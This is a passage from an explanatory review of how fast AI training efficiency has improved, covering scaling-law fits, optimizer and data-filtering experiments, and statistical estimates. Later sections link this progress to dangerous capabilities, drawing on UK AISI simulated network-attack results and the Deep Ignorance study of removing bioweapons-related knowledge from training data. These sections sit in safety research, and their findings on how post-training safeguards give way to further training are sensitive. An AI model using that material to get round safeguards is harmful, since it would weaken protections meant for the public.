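Small errors in tuning can have this effect because, as Qiu and colleagues note, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in estimated compute at an exponent of 0.05. Wen and colleagues tuned carefully at smaller sizes, then used a fitted trend to choose settings for the largest models. They describe checking that trend with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so a mistake in Muon's settings at that size could have gone unnoticed.

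Two later papers suggest that the gain persists. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted almost the same exponent, about 0.05, to AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. To reach a given loss, AdamW needed 1.55× as much compute as Muon (confidence interval 1.49× to 1.63×) and 2.01× as much as the modified version. Equal exponents imply that these savings stay constant as compute grows.

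*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested two much larger mixture-of-experts models, neither of them a standard transformer. One had 3 billion active parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the other had 8 billion and trained on 1 trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, at budgets of about 5×10²² FLOP, roughly eight times the budget at which the fit by Wen and colleagues predicts that Muon would fall behind. The models differ too much from those used in the fit for this to be a direct test, but the predicted reversal now looks doubtful. That prediction extrapolated to only about four times the compute of the largest run used in the fit, far less than the extrapolation for LSTMs.

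A method's lead in loss can also shrink while its compute-equivalent gain stays constant. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that Muon's lead in loss narrows as models grow, with tokens per parameter held fixed, but a constant gain would produce the same pattern. If an old method always needs 1.4 times as much compute as a new one and the exponent is 0.093, its removable loss is always about 3% higher. The absolute gap therefore shrinks as the removable loss falls.

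The same paper reports a more serious problem for Muon. When initial training went beyond 2.4 billion tokens, models trained with AdamW did better than those trained with Muon after fine-tuning on mathematics questions, and forgot less of what they had already learned. A gain measured at the end of initial training may therefore disappear or reverse after fine-tuning.

In principle, a better optimizer could change the exponent. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) demonstrated this in a simplified mathematical model in which only the last layer of a network learns. As the network grew, loss fell with an exponent of 0.31 for a Muon-like optimizer and 0.12 for plain gradient descent. Ramani and Jain say it is an open question whether anything similar happens in large language models. The nearly equal exponents measured in real language models suggest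 that any such effect is small.

Whichever side is right, newer optimizers contribute at most about 2×, which is small next to a total in the thousands. The dispute matters more for the LSTM results. If the fitted trend missed how an LSTM's best settings change with size, the larger LSTMs were less well tuned than the smaller ones. The fitted LSTM exponent would then be too low, and when extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, a small tuning error would account for a large part of the transformer's apparent gain.

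### Data filtering

Filtering web text improves small training runs, but it may make models worse if they are trained with enough compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages. The loosest filter kept about half the text, and the strictest, which reproduces the method behind a popular training dataset, kept 2.1%. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times if necessary.

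The unfiltered text produced the worst models of the six datasets when compute was low, but the best at the largest amount of compute. A model with 15 million parameters never seemed likely to do better when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did.

This is probably because filters remove useful text along with the rubbish. A large model soon learns what it can from a small filtered dataset, and then gains more from varied, low-quality text than from seeing the same text again. Mohri and colleagues tested how much rubbish a model could tolerate by adding documents of random letters and documents with their words shuffled. Both additions hurt the smallest model. The random letters did little harm to larger models, and with enough training most of the shuffled additions improved them, perhaps because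 related words still appeared together.

The compute-equivalent gain from filtering starts above 1× and eventually falls to zero, when training on the unfiltered text reaches a loss that no amount of training on the filtered text can reach.

The largest developers are far from the crossover. With a larger sample, a model needs more training before unfiltered text gives better results. For a one-billion-parameter model, the crossover came after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten passes through 10 billion. Extending this trend to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of it would beat a standard filter, RefinedWeb, at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the 5×10²⁶ FLOP that they cite for the largest initial training runs.

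This projection deserves as much caution as the one for LSTMs, because the full archive is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample tested. Two methods of extrapolation gave similar answers, but both start from the same experiments. Text written by AI models could delay the crossover by giving developers more high-quality material. The experiments also covered only dense transformers, and bad data may harm mixture-of-experts models more.

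Filtering helps less when good text is scarce relative to compute. More compute alone doesn't weaken it, because a developer who can still find fresh, high-quality text has no reason to repeat text or accept worse material. The experiment that crossed recipes with datasets found a 12× gain from newer data, but its runs were small enough that even a very strict filter would leave plenty of text. The same filters would probably produce a smaller gain for a developer who had nearly run out of filtered text.

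### Tests at larger scale

Epoch AI calls for repeating the LSTM experiment with more compute, and for including better data and post-training. It doubts that gains that grow with compute can fully explain recent progress, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data seems a more likely cause of that improvement.

A useful test could be run well below frontier scale. The fitted laws predict that an LSTM trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP would only match a transformer trained with 2×10¹⁷ FLOP, which is about the size of the largest transformer run in the original experiment. If the gain instead stopped growing at 14×, the LSTM would match a transformer trained with 7×10¹⁷ FLOP. The researchers who crossed recipes with datasets trained many models at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so runs of this size are feasible. Tuning the LSTMs well enough to make the result convincing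 would be harder.

Published models can also be used to look for gains that depend on compute, but few are suitable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common capability scale, assumes in its main estimate of algorithmic progress that better methods raise capability by the same amount at every compute budget. It acknowledges that better methods could instead make capability rise faster with compute. Testing this would require frontier models trained with substantially different amounts of compute, and the paper leaves it for future work.

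Even less is known about reinforcement learning, which has probably done more than any other recent change to improve what models can do. Forethought suspects that its benefits grow with scale. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving sooner than large ones. But Forethought knows of no published experiment that measures the gain as a function of compute. Such an experiment would be hard to design because the result also depends on all the earlier stages of training.

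If larger experiments confirm that the most important past inventions depended on scale, part of the reason may be what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to keep adding compute. If compute had been fixed, they might have put more effort into improving small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Gundlach and colleagues describe an opposite selection effect. Researchers usually try new ideas on small models first, so they may discard methods that look useless or even harmful at that size but would help in much larger runs.

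## Statistical estimates from published models

Researchers can also estimate algorithmic progress without training any models, by comparing models that developers have already published. This method covers more inventions than any experiment has, and much larger models. But nobody controlled how the published models differ. Newer ones usually have better algorithms, more compute and more data, so the estimate depends on the assumptions researchers use to separate these effects.

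### A scaling law that changes with time

Ho and colleagues gathered results for about 400 language models, of which 231 had enough information to use. They measured performance by perplexity on Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles. They took the longer form of the scaling law and let its terms for model size and data shrink over the years:

L = P · N^(−p) · e^(−u·t) + Q · D^(−q) · e^(−w·t)

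N and D are again model size and dataset size, with exponents p and q. The new quantities are t, the number of years since a reference date, and u and w, which set how fast loss falls with time alone. The equation leaves out irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

The annual rate of progress comes from ratios of these coefficients. One year multiplies the model-size term by e^(−u). A developer could get the same reduction by making the model e^(u/p) times larger, so a year of progress is worth that much extra size. It is also worth e^(w/q) times more data. Compute is roughly proportional to size times data, so the two gains multiply:

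gain per year = e^(u/p + w/q)

halving time in years = ln 2 / (u/p + w/q)

The fitted values are p = 0.068, u = 0.004, q = 0.040 and w = 0.036, so u/p is 0.06 and w/q is 0.90. Together, these imply a gain of 2.6× a year, or a halving time of 8.7 months. The published estimate of 8.4 months is the median of 100 fits to resampled data, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Nearly all of this progress appears in the data term, but neither u nor w is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When one is higher in a resampled fit, the other is lower, so only their combined effect is reasonably stable. The fit therefore can't show whether developers learned to use parameters or data more efficiently. It also can't separate more efficient use of data from improvements in the data itself.

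Dividing by a number as small as 0.04 makes the result sensitive to small changes in the inputs. With w held at 0.036, moving q from one end of its confidence interval to the other changes the gain from the data term from 4.8× to 1.8× a year.

Uncertainty in the rate compounds over time. Over ten years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 20,000×, close to the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues report. A halving time of 14.3 months gives only about 340×, and one of 4.5 months gives about 100 million×. The 3,360× that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed from experiments lies well inside that range, so uncertainty in the rate may be enough to explain the gap between the two totals. Ho and colleagues urge caution about the 22,000× because no comparison within their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×.

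### The transformer, and the split between compute and algorithms

To estimate what the transformer contributed, Ho and colleagues added a factor that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion. They found a reduction of 4.6%, which they converted to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2× at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. The gain equals almost two years of algorithmic progress at their estimated rate.

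The 4.6% and the 7.2× imply a scaling exponent of about 0.024. If the true exponent were twice as large, the same 4.6% reduction would correspond to only 2.7×.

The estimate also barely changes with scale. It is 6.6× at 10²² FLOP, whereas the scaling experiments on LSTMs suggest a gain of hundreds or thousands of times at that budget. This isn't strong evidence against the experiments, because the estimated gain can't grow much with scale when it comes from a factor that lowers loss by the same proportion at every size.

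Ho and colleagues divide the credit between compute and algorithms in two ways. The simpler one compares growth rates. Physical compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, and algorithms contributed a further factor of 22,000, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold. On a log scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth.

They also used Shapley values to assign credit for the fall in predicted perplexity between particular pairs of models. Compute, including larger datasets, generally received 60% to 95% of the credit and algorithms 5% to 40%. In the table, RNN stands for recurrent neural network, the family that includes the LSTM.

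| Older model | Newer model | Larger models and datasets | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 (2021) | 93% | 7% |

The share due to algorithms is smaller for later pairs. Ho and colleagues think this is because developers began increasing compute faster, since their fit shows no slowdown in algorithmic progress. These shares don't reflect the specific algorithms in each model. The equation contains only model size, data and publication date, so any other model that matched GPT-3 on all three would get the same 19%.

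### What the fit assumes

The equation assigns the same efficiency to every model published on a given date, whoever trained it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined this by relating 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to their training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compared with small developers' models, Microsoft's used compute about 60 times as efficiently and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied within companies. Among the main developers, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after adjusting for date and developer.

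The average gain over the whole period was only 7.5×, so models from the same date differed far more than the typical model improved. Some of the spread probably comes from errors in the compute estimates and from models that developers tuned for this kind of test. Even so, a single efficiency level for each date seems to describe the models poorly.

Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, efficiency rose almost 8× between the year ending in September 2023 and the following nine months, then stayed flat until March 2025. Among the ten major developers alone, the total gain was about 2.2× and not statistically significant. These figures exclude reasoning models, which may account for much of the later progress. Ho and colleagues tested their own data for a change of pace and found a pronounced one only around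 the start of 2017, but they had too few models to detect modest changes.

Progress may also differ between tasks, and a single annual rate would average over those differences. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models to estimate the best score developers can reach with a given amount of initial training compute. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to earlier models also described later ones well, but on mathematics the best attainable score kept rising.

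Finally, the equation assumes that a year of algorithmic progress improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted results for held-out models about as well as their main version did, so their data can't settle whether gains depend on scale. The assumption does fail for LSTMs and transformers at the sizes researchers have tested. No experiment has reached frontier budgets, however, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* overstates the case for those budgets when it calls the evidence against constant gains conclusive. The failure of the assumption matters most for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress might amount to only 20×, less than the 32× that hardware would gain if its efficiency doubled every two years.

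### Selection bias

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that differences between developers are probably related to how much compute and data each developer used, and that this biases the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. The differences would do little harm to the estimate if they were unrelated to compute and data use.

In any year, some developers have better methods than others, and the equation has no term for the difference. Developers can learn how good their methods are from small experiments before they decide how much data and compute to put into a large run, so their decision may depend on the quality of their methods. If it does, fitting the equation will attribute some of the effect of better methods to the amount of data.

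Suppose developers with better methods use less data because they need less to release a leading model. Models trained on more text then tend to have worse methods, which makes extra text look less useful than it is, so the fitted q is too low. Because datasets have also grown over the years, a fit that underestimates the effect of that growth can attribute too much improvement to the passage of time, making w too high. Both errors raise w/q, so algorithmic progress looks faster than it was.

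If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the errors reverse and progress looks slower than it was. This could happen because a company that is good at collecting and processing data is often good at research too.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated it using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year. The standard fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking these exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

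The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, which would make progress look faster than it was, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

Whitfill's main evidence that the bias is large is a comparison of data exponents. The exponent is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where researchers keep the algorithm fixed and change only the amount of data and the model size, but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The annual rate is w/q, where q is the data exponent, so if w is right and q should be 0.37, the fit overstates the rate by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two kinds of study could differ for many other reasons.

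Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and offered a different explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4×10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Within much of that range, a scaling law with their low exponents has a similar slope to the one from controlled experiments, and the two differ clearly only at smaller and larger budgets. Their data may therefore not be enough to distinguish the exponents.

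Omitting the irreducible loss could also explain part of the gap. Suppose the loss is 3.0, of which 1.9 is irreducible, and the true data exponent is 0.37. Using 6.5 times more data halves the removable part, from 1.1 to 0.55, but the total falls only from 3.0 to 2.45. A researcher who treated all the loss as removable would calculate an exponent of 0.11 instead of 0.37. The same mistake would shrink w by about the same proportion, so the ratio w/q, and therefore the annual rate, would hardly change.

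Ho and colleagues give this explanation little weight because adding an irreducible loss to the equation left their exponents almost unchanged. But the estimated irreducible loss was about zero, far below the 1.9 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for a different collection of text, so the check doesn't rule the explanation out.

A full ninefold overstatement is hard to believe. It would stretch the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, so ten years of progress would yield only about a 3× gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9× gain just from replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer at a very small scale. Selection would also have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. Under Whitfill's formula, a developer who used ten times more data than was normal for the year would have to use it about eight times less efficiently. A smaller bias is quite possible, and the published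 confidence interval doesn't account for it.

Whitfill suggests experiments as one solution. Another is to find events that change how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their algorithms, as an unexpected delay in chip deliveries might.

### Estimates across many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, replaces perplexity with a broader measure of capability. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models have taken all the same tests, so the researchers estimated a capability C for each model, and a difficulty B and a steepness s for each benchmark, to fit

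score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − B)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers then related capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the same family. These models share a training recipe, which reduces the selection problem because differences in recipe can't distort the effect of compute. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the gain was about 6× a year.

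The result is again a ratio with a small denominator, and it varies widely with the method.

| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| k from Llama 2 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| k from Llama 3.1 | 20× | 7× to 50× |
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Finding later models that matched earlier ones with less compute | 10× | 2× to 400× |

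The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The 2.7× estimate is probably too low because pooling all models overstates compute's contribution. Models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms.

Estimating algorithmic progress by comparing individual models can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would increase by a factor of about 244 million (5¹²) in a year.

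All these methods treat gains as independent of scale, which the researchers had too little data to test.

Progress on this measure may not be steady either. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. The Rosetta Stone study found a similar change, from 0.35 capability units a year to 0.69. If compute grew 5× a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, algorithmic progress would have had to rise from about 1.6× a year to 12×. The acceleration is plausible, since it roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. But when the researchers tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

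### How much the estimates agree

Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho, a joint first author on the 2024 paper, reassessed the evidence. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Over three years, the ends of that range compound to reductions of 8× and 125,000×.

This is much faster than the 2024 estimate of about 3× a year, partly because it includes post-training, which the earlier paper left out. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to measure that part reliably. Ho also calls Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 paper. A later analysis with updated data widened that paper's 95% confidence interval from 1.8×–6.3× a year (converted from its halving time) to 1.5×–64× a year.

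Ho finds the estimate of 10× a year surprising. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two designs are fairly similar, and Ho isn't convinced that better data and gains that grow with compute are enough to explain the difference.

Ho still thinks that progress of several times a year is likely, partly because different methods all give results consistent with it, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence. One of those methods uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured how the time horizon increases with training compute within two families of models. They attributed the rest of its growth over the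 years to algorithms, and estimated algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year.

However, this is not independent confirmation. Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 as one of their two model families and inferred time horizons from benchmark scores for most of their comparisons. The Rosetta Stone study also relied on Llama 3.1, and both studies used Epoch AI's compute data, so an error in those shared sources would affect both estimates. Both also assume that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale. If developers' choices or scale-dependent gains bias one estimate upwards, they may well bias the other upwards too.

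Some estimates that look alike measure different things. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares the eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year, and an estimate of 3× a year based on the falling price of using models. Byrnes argues that the eight-month figure mostly reflects gains that grow with compute, that Amodei's probably counts some hardware improvements twice, and that the price estimate mostly reflects distillation, the training of small models on the outputs of larger ones. If so, the three estimates are similar largely by coincidence.

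*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines Ho and colleagues' estimate, an estimate based on prices, and Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month halving time for image classifiers. Ho and colleagues, who include Erdil and Besiroglu, adapted their method from the image classifier paper, so any bias in that method could affect both papers' estimates. Averaging them would reduce random error but not any shared bias.

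## From training efficiency to dangerous capabilities

Most studies of algorithmic progress measure how well a model predicts text or answers short quiz questions. Someone forecasting dangerous capabilities wants to know when a model will be able to break into a company's network or guide a novice through making a weapon. A model that predicts text better is more likely to have such abilities, but they also depend on its later training, on the tools and computing time it has when it runs, and on whether it can get through many steps without making a mistake it can't recover from.

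### From loss to task success

On a long task, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. If the mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Error rate per step | Success on a 100-step task | Success on a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Practically 0% |
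| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Increasing accuracy per step by 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the success rate on the 100-step task from 37% to 90%. On the 1,000-step task, the success rate rises from almost zero to more than a third.

The length of task that a model completes half the time changes more smoothly than its success rate on one fixed task, which is one reason to track length instead. This length is 69 steps at a 1% error rate per step and 693 steps at 0.1%, so a tenfold cut in errors makes it ten times longer.

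A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allows a rough check of the formula. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Under the formula, a 30% chance of finishing requires 96.3% accuracy per step, and a model with that accuracy would complete about 18 steps on average before failing. That is fairly close to 22, given only ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. By the same calculation, the error rate per step had fallen from 3.7% to 1.6%.

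Models can notice and fix their own mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. Some steps are also much harder than others. If one step requires a skill the model lacks, the success rate stays at zero however reliable the model becomes at the other steps, then jumps when the model acquires the skill.

Estimating accuracy per step from loss is harder. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the few tokens that decide whether a step works hardly affect it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, for example, sigmoid attention barely raised the loss but cut benchmark scores by a third.

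Loss is a better guide when models share a training recipe. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Training compute explained 91% of the variation in time horizon, on log scales, after they adjusted for differences between families and benchmarks. When they replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, the figure rose to 95%. But crediting progress to algorithms means comparing models with different recipes, and loss is a less reliable guide in those comparisons. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, for example, the best mathematics score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

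### Post-training, reasoning and inference compute

Loss at the end of initial training also does not reflect anything developers do afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from these later steps, including letting a model use more computing power to work through a problem before answering.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that techniques such as better prompting and access to tools were each usually worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. These figures come from much weaker models than today's, tested on tasks that suited each technique. In 2025, Ho and Berg put the gain from reasoning models at about 10-fold, which is a full year of progress at Ho's best guess of the overall rate. Multiplying this gain by the earlier ones would probably count some benefits twice, because some of the older prompting techniques also got models to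 work step by step.

Inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs, can change the result of a test without any change to the model. To compare models over time, AISI normally limits them to 2.5 million tokens per cyber task. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that more would help further. Recent models benefit most from the extra tokens, so better training seems to increase the benefit of inference compute. An ablation with a low token limit would therefore underestimate how much an attacker with a large token budget gains from better training.

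### Reinforcement learning and scale

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling experiments, though far fewer than initial training. The largest public study, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. The researchers mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured its pass rate, which is the share of its attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They then fitted the curve

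R = R_start + (R_max − R_start) / (1 + (C_half / C)^B)

where R is the pass rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute. The pass rate begins at R_start and approaches a ceiling, R_max. C_half is the compute that achieves half the total improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

When two methods have different ceilings, the compute-equivalent gain depends on the target pass rate. In one test, Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, and the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Suppose the old and new methods both start from a pass rate of 0.30 and have the same C_half, with B equal to 1. The gain is then 1.75× for a target of 0.40, 5.5× for 0.50 and 10× for 0.51. Above 0.52 there is no finite gain, because the old method cannot reach those targets with any amount of compute.

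The benefit of this improvement also depends on which others are present. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted them one at a time. Removing the precise arithmetic from ScaleRL made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. They found the same pattern for the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model. Adding a newer loss function to the basic recipe raised the ceiling substantially, but putting the old one back into ScaleRL barely changed the ceiling and lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77.

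These changes behave like substitutes, since each helps a lot alone but little once the others are in place. The transformer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested behaved like complements, so a forecaster can't apply the same correction to every list of separate gains. The overlap may also depend on the model. Removing the precise arithmetic did hurt a larger mixture-of-experts model, so Khatri and colleagues recommend keeping it.

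Some choices looked worse in short runs but better in long ones, so a researcher with a small budget would have rejected them. Small batches improved the model faster at first, but larger batches overtook them. Letting the model generate up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the model's maximum performance.

These results show that the gain from a particular method can depend on the amount of reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning as a whole helps large models more than small ones. The mixture-of-experts model, which uses 17 billion parameters at a time, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This fits Forethought's suspicion that the benefits grow with scale. But the comparison is between final pass rates, and the larger model may have had a higher pass rate before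 reinforcement learning began.

Success on a task can be predictable, at least within a single training run. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of chip time, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. But this is only a twofold extrapolation, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning matters mainly because it helps models with tasks unlike those in training, and knows of no clear public method for measuring this effect.

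### Splitting the growth in time horizon

Time horizons come closer to what a forecaster of dangerous capabilities needs, because they measure whole tasks and include the effects of post-training. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the measure for software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a doubling time of 218 days, or growth of 3.2× a year. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. At that growth rate, the roughly eight doublings needed to reach one month of work would take 4.8 years from o1's release. If o1's true time horizon were twice as long, that date would come only 218 days sooner, but a doubling time of four months would shorten the wait to 2.7 years. METR's more recent estimates range from four to seven months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which uses them to model a takeoff.

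Whitfill and colleagues split this growth between compute and algorithms. They assume that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A, and that the relationship is a power law:

Y = k · (A · C)^γ

The exponent γ comes from the Llama and Qwen families, where the algorithms stay roughly the same and only compute changes. It is about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. If g is each quantity's yearly growth in natural logarithms, the equation becomes

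g_Y = γ · (g_C + g_A)

and therefore

g_A = g_Y / γ − g_C

For example, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year. At γ = 0.454, that takes about 14× more effective compute each year. If training compute supplies 3.9×, algorithms must supply the other 3.5×, which is the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate. On a log scale, compute and algorithms would each account for about half the growth. The 95% confidence interval for algorithms runs from about 2× to 37× a year.

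This estimate is sensitive to γ, which comes from only two families of models. With the other figures unchanged, a γ of 0.35 would imply algorithmic progress of 7.7× a year, and a γ of 0.55 would imply 2.2×. The time horizons of the largest models in the two families were also somewhat shorter than a straight line would predict, which suggests that γ falls as compute grows. If γ is lower for frontier models, the split understates the contribution of algorithms.

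The equation has no term for inference compute. Models since o1 have used more of it, and any resulting growth in time horizon counts as algorithmic progress. Some of that growth might stop if developers could no longer afford longer answers. The equation also assumes that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale.

To forecast with the model, Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic research. In the long run, algorithmic progress then slows in proportion to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When they included researchers as another input, using figures for OpenAI and assuming that its staff kept growing at the same rate, the reduction was about 45% instead of 50%. The simpler version rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, so it isn't evidence against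 one.

Software time horizons have been a reasonable guide to hacking ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, based on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over a similar period. The two sets of tasks require many of the same skills, so we can't tell from this agreement whether biological skills are advancing at a similar pace.

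### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

In the most direct ablation of a dangerous capability, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested whether removing certain documents from the training data would leave a model ignorant of facts related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Each run took about 2.3×10²² FLOP, more than ten million times the compute of a training run in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues.

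The researchers used another language model to compile a list of suspicious terms from biology papers. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents used in the main training stage and 9.4% of those used in a shorter final stage. For the models trained on filtered data, they repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

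O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

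The filtered models also substantially resisted learning the relevant biology, even after O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of it. Safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth of that amount of training text.

This experiment shows that a dangerous kind of knowledge can depend on a small part of the training data that general ability hardly needs. A study using general quizzes would have given the removed documents almost no credit. Two models with the same effective compute can therefore differ greatly in their knowledge of weapons, and a forecast based on effective compute alone would not capture the difference.

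However, the filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web may depend more on reading and reasoning than on memory, and reading and reasoning improve with general progress. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model might add little. This argument is less convincing when the information is scattered across many technical papers. A safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of dangerous topics stopped the models from using the supplied passages, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

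The experiment tested only one model size, so it doesn't show whether filtering works as well for larger models. It also measured factual knowledge, not whether a model could help someone carry out laboratory work. Developers rely on tests of the finished model to assess that. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

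### A cyber test that went from never to always

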